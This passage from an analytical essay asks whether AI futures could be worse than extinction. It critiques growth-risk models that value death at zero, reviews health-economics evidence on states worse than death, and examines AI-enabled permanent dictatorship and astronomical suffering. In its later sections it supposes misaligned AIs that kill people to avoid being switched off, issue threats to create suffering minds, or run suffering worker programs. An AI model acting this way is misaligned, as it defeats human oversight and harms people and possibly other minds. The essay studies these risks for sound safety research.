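Bostrom then allows for the quality of life. With q₀ and q₁ for quality before and after the launch, and m₀ and m₁ for the yearly risk of death, the launch is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If AI added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the cutoff would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good. The formula does not include consumption, so it is unaffected by the sharply diminishing returns that lower the cutoffs of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner.

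Every outcome is at least as good as death because the model assumes that failure kills everyone immediately, adding no further years, and that both quality weights are positive. Positive weights also exclude anyone whose life is already worse than death. As q₀ approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 100%, and Bostrom says that sick, poor and miserable people should prefer an earlier launch. If q₀ were negative, the cutoff would exceed 100%, and the person would welcome even a launch that was certain to kill her.

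The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. In most of his paper, Bostrom lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, and the planner is then much more cautious. Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the discount rate is 3%, and life after a successful launch is twice as good as now. The formula in his appendix then implies that an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 25%. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, that limit would rise only to 34%, because waiting would still improve the odds of reaching it.

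In these models, a failed launch leaves people with only the years they lived before it. Bostrom also adds risk aversion about the length of life, using a CRRA function that raises a person's total quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74. This function has no real value when the total is negative. An immediate launch that led to lives worse than death would produce a negative total, so a modeller could not add that outcome without changing the function. Bostrom also checks his results with an exponential function, which gives broadly similar launch dates and would need no change because it accepts negative totals.

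### Survivors of a misaligned AI

Bostrom recognizes that people might survive a failed launch, but he treats this only as a reason to tolerate more risk. His 97% is the highest tolerable probability that AI causes human extinction. He adds that the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because it is far from certain that such an AI would kill everyone.

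Suppose the superintelligence is certain to be misaligned, but there is a 10% chance that it lets people live and gives them the same 1,400 years of ordinary life. Their life expectancy is then 140 years, compared with 40 if nobody launches it, so the launch is worthwhile even though misalignment is certain.

Bostrom counts the chance that a misaligned AI would leave people alive as a point in favour of launching, but it is one only if the survivors have good lives. The AI might also leave them in conditions they would be desperate to escape, and the technology that extends a good life to 1,400 years could do the same for a bad one. Bostrom does not mention this possibility.

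He also suggests a more general measure of doom, the expected fraction of the population that dies when someone launches superintelligence. By that measure, an AI that killed half of humanity and enslaved the rest would cause a doom of 50%, and an AI that enslaved everyone without killing anyone would cause a doom of zero.

Bostrom treats tyranny as a danger of stopping AI development rather than of continuing it. He warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful apparatus of control that pushes the future toward totalitarianism, and that an international ban might eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. He doesn't quantify either danger. A reader who added one to his model would also need to add the corresponding danger of continuing development, that a government or company that controlled superintelligence might use it to stay in power.

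Some of his omissions follow from the paper's stated scope. He limits it to what he calls mundane considerations, and the subjects he postpones include the moral status of digital minds, so the calculation leaves out any suffering of AI systems themselves. Those limits do not exclude the suffering of people under a hostile AI.

### Spending to prevent a catastrophe

The same assumption affects estimates of how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, has a planner divide this year's income between consumption and work that reduces a one-time risk of catastrophe. The planner counts the value of the future only if humanity survives. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

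s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

Here effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is about 180 years of consumption. Even with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the planner spends nearly 2% of income on safety.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk before any spending from between zero and 2%. The planner spent 8.1% of GDP on average. Spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, because the risk was small or spending could do little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, average spending rose to 20.7%. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these simulations.

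The 180 measures what people lose by dying, so a catastrophe worse than death would require a larger number. If people lost twice as much in the catastrophe as they would by dying, the 1.8% would become 3.6%, provided that safety spending was equally effective against it.

Growiec and Prettner get much higher figures than Jones. With logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Their planner values the whole future and can eliminate the risk, whereas the people in Jones's model care only about their own lives and can remove only part of it. Both calculations give the catastrophe itself a value of zero.

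Jones's model covers only the case where people die, but one of the dangers he has in mind could also leave them alive under an AI's control. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes Jones's two worst cases. In one, someone uses AI to engineer a virus that could kill everyone. In the other, a superintelligence wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Jones introduces the second danger in his slides with a question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, about how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than they are. People who failed to keep that power might die, or they might live on under whatever rules the AI imposed.

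### Minimizing the probability of catastrophe

Some results about growth and risk do not depend on how bad the catastrophe is. In Jones's first model, a planner who switches the AI off is perfectly safe from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if dangerous technology already exists, stopping technological growth is dangerous too. They find that the growth rate that makes a catastrophe least likely is typically above zero and may easily be high.

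One reason is that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a risk of 0.1% a year, passing through it in 10 years instead of 20 cuts the risk from about 2% to 1%. Another is that richer societies will pay more for safety.

In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) define the hazard rate as the risk of existential catastrophe per period. The growth rate that minimizes total risk is the same whether the catastrophe is extinction or something worse, so this result doesn't depend on death being the worst outcome. But it treats all catastrophes alike. If faster progress halved the chance of extinction but added a smaller chance of permanent tyranny, total risk could fall while expected harm rose. A planner would need a value for each outcome to tell whether expected harm had risen.

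An extension of Jones's first model adds a pause, during which safety research lowers the yearly risk of running AI. It still counts every year after a failure as zero. A longer pause can therefore make extinction less likely, but the model can't represent a pause that turns an outcome worse than extinction into extinction, or the reverse.

The table lists what each model counts as failure and which assumption prevents anything from ranking lower.

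| Model | Bad outcome | Value assigned | What excludes a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Extinction; the definition of doom also includes permanent disempowerment | 0 | Consumption stays at or above subsistence, where utility is 0 |
| harsimony | Extinction | 0 | Population and consumption only grow |
| Bostrom | Immediate death of everyone | No further years of life | Quality-of-life weights are positive, and failure leaves no survivors |
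| Jones, on safety spending | Death of everyone | 0 | The future counts only if humanity survives |
| Jones's first model with a pause added | Extinction | 0 | Survivors are always at least as rich as people today |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Existential catastrophe | None needed to find the growth rate with the least risk | A single probability covers every kind of catastrophe |

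## Do people judge any outcome to be worse than death?

Many people judge some outcomes to be worse than death, at least when the outcome is a severe illness of their own. Health economists score death at 0, as the AI modellers do, but they allow negative scores, and members of the British public have given them to the worst states of health since the 1990s. On a scale where full health is 1, the newest British figures put the worst state slightly below −0.5. The respondents were imagining illness, however, not life under tyranny. An old argument in economics also holds that nobody who is free to end their life can be worse off than dead.

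### Years of life and their quality

Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, to compare treatments with different benefits, such as a medicine that adds two years to a patient's life and one that relieves pain for twenty. They multiply the years a person spends in a state of health by a weight for how good that state is, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it brings (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026).

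The weights come from interviews, often using a method called the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health and offers a choice between living in it for ten years and living for a shorter time in full health, followed in both cases by death. The interviewer then varies the shorter time until the person finds the two options equally good. If someone thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years of chronic pain, the weight for that pain is 7/10, or 0.7.

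The question doesn't work if he would rather die at once than live the ten years, so interviewers ask a different one. He can either die immediately or live ten more years, some in the bad state and the rest in full health. Suppose he finds the two options equally good when the ten years consist of four in the bad state followed by six in full health. The six healthy years, worth 6 QALYs, must cancel the four bad ones, so each bad year is worth −6/4, or −1.5. In general, the weight is minus the number of healthy years divided by the number of bad ones.

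The original version of this question put the healthy years first. *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead* (Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya, 2008) describes a problem with that order. Respondents might assume that they could enjoy the good years and end their lives before the bad ones began, in which case their answers would not measure how bad they think the later state is. The main British study put the bad years first to avoid this, but some respondents may find it hard to believe in a full recovery from a terrible illness.

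Most time trade-off studies don't ask whether a health state is worse than death. Of the 369 studies that Tilling and her colleagues reviewed, 333 assumed that every state was better than death, and only 29 had a procedure for states that were worse. Over half of the studies asked only about people's own current health, often in clinical trials. Patients in the 333 studies could not rate their condition as worse than death, however bad they thought it was. Models of AI risk that treat death as the worst outcome impose the same restriction.

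### Three sets of British values

The most widely used British weights are for health states described by a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 possible states of health. A newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels and 3,125 states. A value set is a list of weights, one for each state.

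Dolan (1997), in *Modelling valuations for health states*, estimated weights for all 243 health states from interviews in which about 3,000 British adults each valued 13 of them. About a third of the states had negative weights, meaning they were valued as worse than death. The lowest weight was −0.594, for the state with extreme problems in all five areas.

In a five-level set published for England in 2018, the worst state scored only −0.285 and about 5% of states had negative scores. NICE declined to use the set after independent reviewers raised concerns about the interviews and the statistical model, although *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) notes that the reviewers' findings are still disputed.

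The newest value set comes from Rowen and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. In 2023 they interviewed 1,200 adults from all four UK nations, each of whom valued ten health states. The worst state scored −0.567, close to the 1997 figure. NICE has used this set since 27 August 2026.

| Value set | Lowest weight | States with negative weights | English adults scoring below zero |
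|---|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels (1997) | −0.594 | About a third | 1.5% |
| England, five levels (2018) | −0.285 | About 5% | 0.7% |
| UK, five levels (2026) | −0.567 | Roughly one in seven (estimate) | 1.2% |

The estimate of one in seven assumes that the new weights follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with the average and spread reported in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026). The same approximation gives about a third for the 1997 set, which is correct.

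The last column shows how Cheng and colleagues scored questionnaires from a national health survey, which about 7,000 adults completed in 2014 and a similar number in 2017. About one adult in a hundred was in a state with a negative weight. The survey left out people in communal establishments, so the true share is probably higher. A negative weight means that a sample of the public, most of them in much better health, would on average dislike being in that state more than being dead. It does not mean that the people in that state wanted to die.

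The worst states have similar weights in the two UK sets, but the average weight rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions using the new weights. QALY gains rose by an average of 12.5% for cancer medicines, which mostly extend life, and fell by 37.5% for medicines for other conditions that improved life without lengthening it. When states of illness are rated further above death, keeping people alive produces more QALYs and relieving their illness produces fewer.

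### How the scale acquired a floor

The second time trade-off question has no natural lower limit, so the lowest possible weight depended on the units the researchers chose. If a woman would accept only three months in the bad state, and only if nine years and nine months of full health followed, her answer gives a weight of −9.75/0.25, or −39. The lowest possible weight would have been −9 with units of whole years and −119 with units of months. Refusing to accept any time in the state implies a weight of minus infinity.

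Even one such answer can dominate an average. If nine people give a state a weight of 0.5 and a tenth person gives it −39, the average is −3.45, although nine of the ten would much rather live in the state than die.

The British researchers therefore rescaled the negative answers by dividing the number of healthy years by the full ten years instead of by the years in the bad state. The woman's −39 became −0.975, the man's −1.5 became −0.6, and no answer could fall below −1. In the example with ten people, the average rises from −3.45 to 0.35, so the state moves from far below death to well above it. The researchers rescaled about a third of all the answers before estimating the value set, so the −0.594 at the bottom of the 1997 set is an average of rescaled answers. The original answers would have put it much lower.

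Other researchers have used different rules. Dividing every negative weight by 39 would turn the man's −1.5 into −0.04, while setting a minimum of −1 would turn it into −1. Depending on the rule, the same answer can place a state barely below death or as far below death as full health is above it.

Tilling and colleagues doubt that −1 is the right limit. They suggest that a year of extreme pain might be bad enough to cancel two years of full health. They also cite a 1994 objection by Donald Patrick and his co-authors that rescaled negative weights no longer measure utility on the same scale as positive ones. An economist who treats them as if they did will underrate a treatment that lifts people out of the worst states. Jeff Richardson and Graeme Hawthorne argued for a tighter limit, −0.25, because they did not believe that anyone could experience a state as bad as −1.

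The interviews may also exaggerate how many states fall below death. In the British data, few states scored close to zero, and the gaps between neighbouring states were at least twice as large there as elsewhere on the scale, possibly because interviewers asked people early on to choose between the state and immediate death. Such a stark choice can make people focus on how bad the state is and overstate their dislike of it.

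Newer interviews use a question that does not need rescaling. *A uniform Time Trade Off method* is part of the effort to find one procedure for states both better and worse than death. In the version now common for states worse than death, a person compares ten years of full health followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter life in full health. If she thinks the twenty years are only as good as four healthy ones, the ten bad years must be worth −6 healthy years, so the weight is −0.6. The lowest possible weight is −1, which results when she gives up every healthy year.

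The man with a weight of −1.5 would value the twenty years at 10 − 15 = −5, so he would refuse them even if the alternative were to die at once, and the interviewer would record −1. An answer of −1 therefore means "−1 or worse". Rowen and colleagues used a Tobit model, a standard statistical method for answers that pile up at a limit, but the interviews cannot measure how far below −1 a person's weight is.

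*Drop Dead*, a 2020 research paper from the Office of Health Economics (OHE) in London, questions whether health economists need to include death on their scale at all, and notes how much effort they have spent on finding negative values. They could leave death out if they only wanted to compare treatments that improve health without affecting survival. Someone weighing AI-driven growth against extinction has to include it, because extinction is one of the outcomes.

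### What seriously ill patients think

The public usually has to imagine the worst health states, so the views of people who are already very ill are valuable. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Rubin, Buehler and Halpern interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between July 2015 and March 2016. All were at least 60 and had advanced cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette.

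The researchers described conditions one at a time and asked patients to rate each as worse than death, neither better nor worse than death, or a little, somewhat or much better than death. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* gives these results for the share who rated a condition equal to death or worse:

| Condition | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | 124 of 180 | 68.9% |
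| Needing a breathing tube to live | 121 of 180 | 67.2% |
| Needing care around the clock | 97 of 180 | 53.9% |

Many patients also rated being bedbound or confused all the time as equal to or worse than death. They were not rejecting every kind of disability, since more than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death. The shares who rated a condition as equal to or worse than death include patients who chose "equal to death", which is compatible with a death floor. Only the "worse than death" answers contradict it.

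In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's centre for behavioural economics in health, Rubin herself advised against taking the answers literally. The patients rated one problem at a time, and each patient may have pictured something different. Incontinence, for example, can be an isolated inconvenience or one sign of a general decline. Focusing on one problem also makes people overlook the rest of their lives. Most of the patients did not have the conditions they rated, so they had to predict how they would feel.

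Whether people judge a health state to be worse than death depends heavily on the patient's circumstances. *Does context matter?* (2025) used people's choices between descriptions of health to work out which EQ-5D-5L states they considered worse than death. With no further context, 12.2% of the states fell below death for people in the UK, 15.5% in Australia and 5.3% in Ireland. When the description added that the patient had three months to live and little support, the shares rose to 24.6%, 32.5% and 14.7%, although the symptoms were the same.

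People may also be thinking of others when they call a condition worse than death. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in three regions of Ghana for *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*. The interviewees named conditions that involved pain, anxiety or depression, or difficulty moving about, and one of their reasons for preferring death was the burden on their families. Preferring death for that reason is a judgement about what would be best overall, and it does not show how bad the life would be for the person living it.

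*Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* adds a similar caution about people who have permanently lost their mental capacities. In several studies, people judged a vegetative state worse than death, and even physicians agreed. But someone who says this may not mean that doctors should let such a patient die. People also considered a chronic minimally conscious state, in which some awareness remains, worse than a vegetative one. That ranking makes sense if they fear being aware of their condition with no way out.

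### If people are free to end their lives

Economists have a general reason to doubt that anyone can be worse off than dead. In 1974, Daniel Hamermesh and Neal Soss published an economic theory of suicide in which a person compares the utility she expects from the rest of her life with the utility of dying. If she is free to end her life and does not, she must prefer living. If the rest of her life is worth V and death is worth zero, she can always choose death, so she ends up with the larger of V and 0, which is never negative.

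The argument concerns her remaining life as a whole. She may live through a terrible year for the sake of later ones, so a single year can have negative value as long as the total does not. If the argument held for everyone, a modeller would have a reason not to value any future below extinction, and the death floor would follow from people's own choices.

However, people's survival shows that they prefer life to death only if they are able to choose. Prisoners under constant watch, small children and people too ill to act or decide cannot. In hospitals, relatives often decide for patients who have lost the capacity to do so, and they sometimes disagree with the staff. *Surrogate Wars* (Fiester) uses the term "value-negative existence" for a clinician's judgement that a patient's life holds more suffering than benefit. Whether or not the clinician is right, the patient's survival reflects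 what others decided, not what the patient prefers. The same would be true under a government or an AI system that had reasons to keep people alive and the power to do it.

Duty and fear also keep people alive. A father may stay alive because his death would be bad for his children, even if his own life is miserable. A planner who takes his survival as proof of his own welfare, and then adds the children's welfare, counts the children twice. Others may believe that suicide is wrong, or fear dying but not being dead.

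Hope works in a similar way. Suppose a captive believes that she has a 10% chance of rescue, which would give her a life worth 100, and a 90% chance of permanent captivity, worth −10. Her prospects are worth 10 − 9 = 1, so she prefers to live. If rescue never comes, or was never possible, her life turns out to be worth −10, though she never wanted to die.

Rubin is cautious about her patients' answers partly because people can adapt to what they once expected to find intolerable. A woman who loses the use of her legs may find new work, new friends and new ways of getting around. If so, her life is better than she had feared, and she was mistaken to judge that it would be worse than death. This supports the death floor, at least for many illnesses. But people can also adapt by no longer wanting what they can't have. A man who has lived under a brutal regime since childhood may no longer miss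 freedom, so his willingness to go on living is weak evidence that his life is going well.

A modeller can allow for exit without assuming that it is always available. Suppose an outcome has a value of −D for someone who has to live through it, and she has a probability a of escaping it through death, which has a value of zero. The outcome then counts as

a × 0 + (1 − a) × (−D) = −(1 − a)D.

The outcome would count as zero, as the death floor requires, if everyone could escape (a = 1), and as the full −D if nobody could. With a at 0.9 and D at 200, it counts as −20. The exit argument can therefore greatly reduce the loss, but eliminates it only if escape is certain.

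This version assumes that she escapes before any harm is done. If escape takes time, the harm that comes first also counts. Let a bad life cost d a year, let ρ be the yearly discount rate, and let h be the yearly chance of escape. Without escape, the outcome is worth −d/ρ, and with it, −d/(ρ + h). The two formulas agree if

a = h / (ρ + h).

At a discount rate of 2%, a 2% yearly chance of escape halves the loss, and an 18% chance reduces it by 90%. This yearly chance, h, counts only people who are both able and willing to leave, so duty, fear and hope lower it just as locked doors do. How large D might be is a separate question, and the limit of −1 in health interviews does little to answer it.

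### From one patient to a whole society

Time trade-off interviews are about a person's own health. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that people can answer differently when asked how a health service should treat everyone. Many say that, at the end of life, improving patients' quality of life should come before extending their lives. This preference fits poorly with the new value set, which favours treatments that extend life even though its weights also come from members of the public.

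The EQ-5D also describes only part of what could make a future terrible. Pain, anxiety and the inability to carry on usual activities are all features of life under torture or forced labour, and pain remains the British public's biggest concern among the five areas. But the questionnaire leaves out captivity, humiliation and the fear of what a guard will do next. People could therefore judge a dystopia to be better or worse than the EQ-5D's worst state, since a captive in good health might find life bearable, while another might also suffer from every symptom on the list.

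People would disagree about the same dystopia, as the patients in Philadelphia disagreed about the same conditions. Suppose that 30% of a population would give their lives a weight of −1 and the other 70% a weight of 0.3. The average is −0.3 + 0.21 = −0.09, so a planner who adds up welfare would rank this society slightly below extinction, although most of its members are glad to be alive. If the 30% were free to leave, their weight would rise to zero and the average to 0.21, and the planner would rank the society above extinction.

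A patient who prefers death to a severe illness is also choosing something different from extinction. Her family lives on after her, and she may think they will be better off without the expense of her care. Extinction leaves nobody to benefit. It also ends the chance that later generations will recover, so a person might prefer a miserable society to none even if she would not want to live in it herself. But if the misery were permanent, later generations would suffer too. Time trade-off interviews cover ten or twenty years of one person's life, so respondents don't choose between a miserable society and extinction.

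## Which AI futures could be worse than extinction, and how likely are they?

Two kinds of AI future might be worse than extinction: a permanent dictatorship over human beings, and a world with vast numbers of suffering minds, many of them digital. Estimates of the chance of a lasting world dictatorship range from under 1% over the next century to 5% over a thousand years. Writers who worry about suffering on a larger scale mostly argue that the risk deserves attention, but don't estimate its probability. Many of these futures would be terrible but not worse than extinction, and people who agree about the facts can disagree about which ones would be worse.

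### A dictatorship that outlives its founder

The most brutal dictatorships of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler ruled for less than thirteen years before Germany lost the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became more normal after Mao's death. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a book chapter excerpted by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was luck.

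In Caplan's explanation, a totalitarian government survives each succession only if the new leaders believe in it as firmly as the old ones did. Shutting out foreign influences would help keep future leaders loyal, but the country then falls behind its rivals. If it opens up to keep pace, its future leaders see how people live elsewhere and lose faith. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer country for its officials to envy. Caplan therefore saw danger in any technology that solves the problem of succession and in any movement towards world government.

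*Stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how AI might counter each of the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: rival states, resistance at home, and the death of the leader. An AI-powered army could make one state stronger than the rest of the world combined. Automated surveillance could find opponents before they had time to organize. A dying dictator could leave an AI in control of the army and the surveillance system, with instructions to keep pursuing his goals. Software does not age, and error correction, which already protects digital files from corruption, could keep those goals the same for centuries.

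In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to run institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years. We can infer little from this about whether anyone would manage it.

Anyone who tried to rule the world would face serious obstacles. No state has come close, other countries would have strong reasons to resist, and some new technologies help rebels as well as governments. 80,000 Hours suggests that a totalitarian group is more likely to shape the long-term future by taking over a single great power and entrenching itself there. Much of humanity would then remain free, and by Caplan's reasoning the example of free countries might eventually undermine the regime.

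### When is tyranny worse than extinction?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls permanent tyranny one form of "unrecoverable dystopia". He distinguishes these dystopias by whether the people in them want them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its will on everyone else. In a second kind, nobody wants the system but people cannot coordinate to change it. In a third, most people mistakenly want it.

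According to passages in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord considers a dystopia an existential catastrophe if entering it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, regardless of how long it lasts. If the regime ends and leaves humanity's prospects intact, it is a "dark age" instead.

Ord's test compares a dystopia with the best future people could have had, whereas the death floor compares it with no future at all, so the two can give different answers. Suppose a world government kept everyone comfortable but prevented all further progress until the sun made Earth uninhabitable. Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe, yet its citizens might be glad to be alive. A brutal regime that collapsed after 500 years and gave way to a flourishing civilization would not count as one under his test, even though many people would have lived and died under it in conditions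 worse than death.

80,000 Hours describes a permanent totalitarian regime as being as bad as extinction, or even worse, because millions or billions of people would have very little hope of recovery. But permanence alone does not make a regime worse than extinction. A longer regime adds more lives, which is worse than extinction only if those lives are, on average, worse than death. Permanence does make individual lives worse by removing any realistic hope of rescue, and that hope may be what keeps some prisoners going.

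The share of people the regime treats terribly matters more. Suppose again that the worst-off, here the people the regime persecutes, have lives worth −1 and that everyone else has a life worth 0.3. The average falls below zero if the regime persecutes more than 23% of the population. If everyone else's life is worth 0.8, the threshold rises to 44%. Past tyrannies killed enormous numbers of people, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years, but most survivors of such regimes still seem to have wanted to live. History therefore offers better evidence that a tyranny can be worse than death for its victims than that it can be worse than extinction overall.

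### Suffering on an astronomical scale

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach that scale if a civilization spread through space. The paper cites one estimate that the energy of a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and another that humanity could settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a tiny fraction of those minds were in agony, they would outnumber everyone who has ever lived.

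By this definition, a future can contain an s-risk and still be wonderful for nearly everyone. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), written by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing s-risks, gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. A planner who adds up welfare would rank this future far above extinction, although it would contain more misery than all of history.

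Sotala and Gloor therefore grade these outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a very large population suffers terribly. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy lives at some point. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all of time.

If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, an unhappy outcome is certain to be worse than extinction only if it is pan-generational, because a shorter unhappy period might lead to a much larger happy one. Under this count, a life of mild misery is as bad as a life of torture. If a tortured life counts as −100 instead, the total falls below zero when about 1% of people are tortured, even if everyone else is happy.

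People also disagree about whether happiness can make up for suffering at all. A classical utilitarian, who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, might accept an astronomical amount of suffering if it came with an even larger amount of happiness. Someone who thinks no amount of pleasure can compensate for torture would not. Others think it is good to make existing people happy but not to create additional happy people. On that view, extinction would be bad for the people it killed, but the loss of future generations would matter little, while creating miserable lives would still be a serious harm. Someone with this view could rank even a mostly happy future below a painless extinction.

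In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) assesses extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because some policies could reduce one danger while making another worse.

### Digital minds that suffer

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks by cause. Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Agential suffering is harm someone inflicts deliberately. Natural suffering, such as that of wild animals, happens without anyone's involvement.

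Factory farming is the usual precedent for incidental suffering. Farmers confine animals because it makes meat cheap, not because they want the animals to suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. The Center for Reducing Suffering regards factory farming as similar in structure to an incidental s-risk but smaller in scale.

A superintelligent AI might cause suffering in the same way. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour effectively, so an AI that needed billions of worker programs might give them something like pain if that made them work better. Sotala and Gloor call such programs suffering subroutines. They add that happiness might be less useful to the AI. One theory in psychology holds that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive emotions encourage people to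 explore and build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers could therefore find fear more useful than joy.

The AI might also run detailed simulations of people to study their behavior and then delete them, which Bostrom has called "mind crime". If it simulated the evolution of life on Earth, it might reproduce the suffering of wild animals. Bostrom has also considered an economy of digital copies of human brains that work all the time, and noted that nobody knows whether happy copies would be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but this depends on happiness continuing to make them more productive.

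It is unclear whether any of these minds could feel anything. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create many that do, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, the AI might create few or no minds that suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the same processes could create happy minds by accident, though it thinks accidental suffering is more likely because the conditions people value highly are harder to produce by chance.

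If an AI killed everyone and then filled a galaxy with suffering digital workers, the outcome would have a value of zero in growth-risk models, the same as a world in which everyone dies and nothing follows. But it could be far worse than zero if digital minds matter morally.

### Would an AI have any use for suffering people?

Suppose a misaligned AI wants to produce as many solar panels as it can. People occupy land, consume energy and might try to switch it off, so the AI has reasons to kill them but none to keep them alive and miserable. Most possible goals have nothing to do with human suffering, so an AI that ends up with a more or less random goal is much more likely to cause extinction than to create a world of tortured people.

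Futures under human control might also avoid the worst outcomes. Sotala and Gloor present the argument for this before disputing it. A civilization that could settle space would also have the resources to give everyone a decent life, and hardly anyone wants the future to be bad for its own sake. People who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy", as one writer they cite puts it, so cheaper alternatives can end cruel practices. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells might do the same for factory farming. Carl Shulman has argued that if future civilizations devote some of their resources to creating the most intense pleasure or suffering their computers can produce, even a weak preference for happiness could make pleasure outweigh suffering.

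The argument from indifference is convincing about AI systems that have no interest in people. It says much less about an AI, or a person with an AI, that does have some interest in them. Threats are one example. Suppose an AI that cares about people is in conflict with an AI that doesn't. The indifferent AI could threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless the other gives up territory. Say the territory is worth 100 to the indifferent AI, and carrying out the threat would cost it 10. If it expects the other side to give in with probability q, making the threat is worthwhile when

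100q > 10(1 − q),

or when q is above 9%. The other side might therefore refuse most such threats and still receive them, and each refusal could lead to suffering that neither AI wanted for its own sake. An AI with a known policy of never giving in would attract fewer threats, but it would have to convince its rivals that it meant it.

Some people want others to suffer. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns about narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic people in power, and cites Hitler and Stalin. Ordinary people can also be cruel when they think the victims deserve it, as Roman crowds were when they watched condemned criminals fight. Sotala and Gloor suggest that better technology could let a government keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them, or let computer game players torment characters who can feel pain. Death has always limited how long a victim can suffer, but a dictator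 who outlawed suicide and cured every disease could remove that limit.

The third way involves an AI whose goals are nearly right. Sotala and Gloor use the example of childbirth in Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia because they thought it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from those people might preserve the pain of childbirth forever, which an AI indifferent to humanity would have no reason to do.

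A programming error could have a similar effect. If an AI has a complete description of what people value and tries to maximize it, reversing a single sign in its code would make it try to minimize it instead. OpenAI researchers made a similar mistake in 2019, when a bug reversed the reward used to train a language model and the model learned to produce sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. Nobody knows how often testing would miss such a mistake in a more powerful system. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that designers never give an AI a complete description of human values, so that a reversed sign could not direct it towards the worst possible outcomes.

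The table shows how these futures differ in who would suffer and in whether they would be worse than extinction.

| Future | Who would suffer | For how long | Worse than extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent world dictatorship | Its subjects, especially those it persecutes | Centuries or longer | For some people alive at the time; for society overall only if the worst lives outweigh the rest |
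| Deliberate cruelty | Prisoners, slaves or digital victims | As long as technology can keep them alive | For the victims; overall, depends on their number and on whether happiness elsewhere can compensate |
| Threats carried out | Minds that the threatened side cares about | As long as the conflict lasts, or longer | As for deliberate cruelty |
| AI with nearly right goals | People in a flawed version of utopia | Possibly forever | Depends on the flaw |
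| Suffering worker programs and simulations | Digital minds | As long as the AI finds them useful | Only if digital minds matter morally |

### Estimates and surveys

In a chapter passage that Econlib (2008) reproduced, Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He called the question complex and his answer a guess. If the risk were the same in every century, it would be about 0.5% per century.

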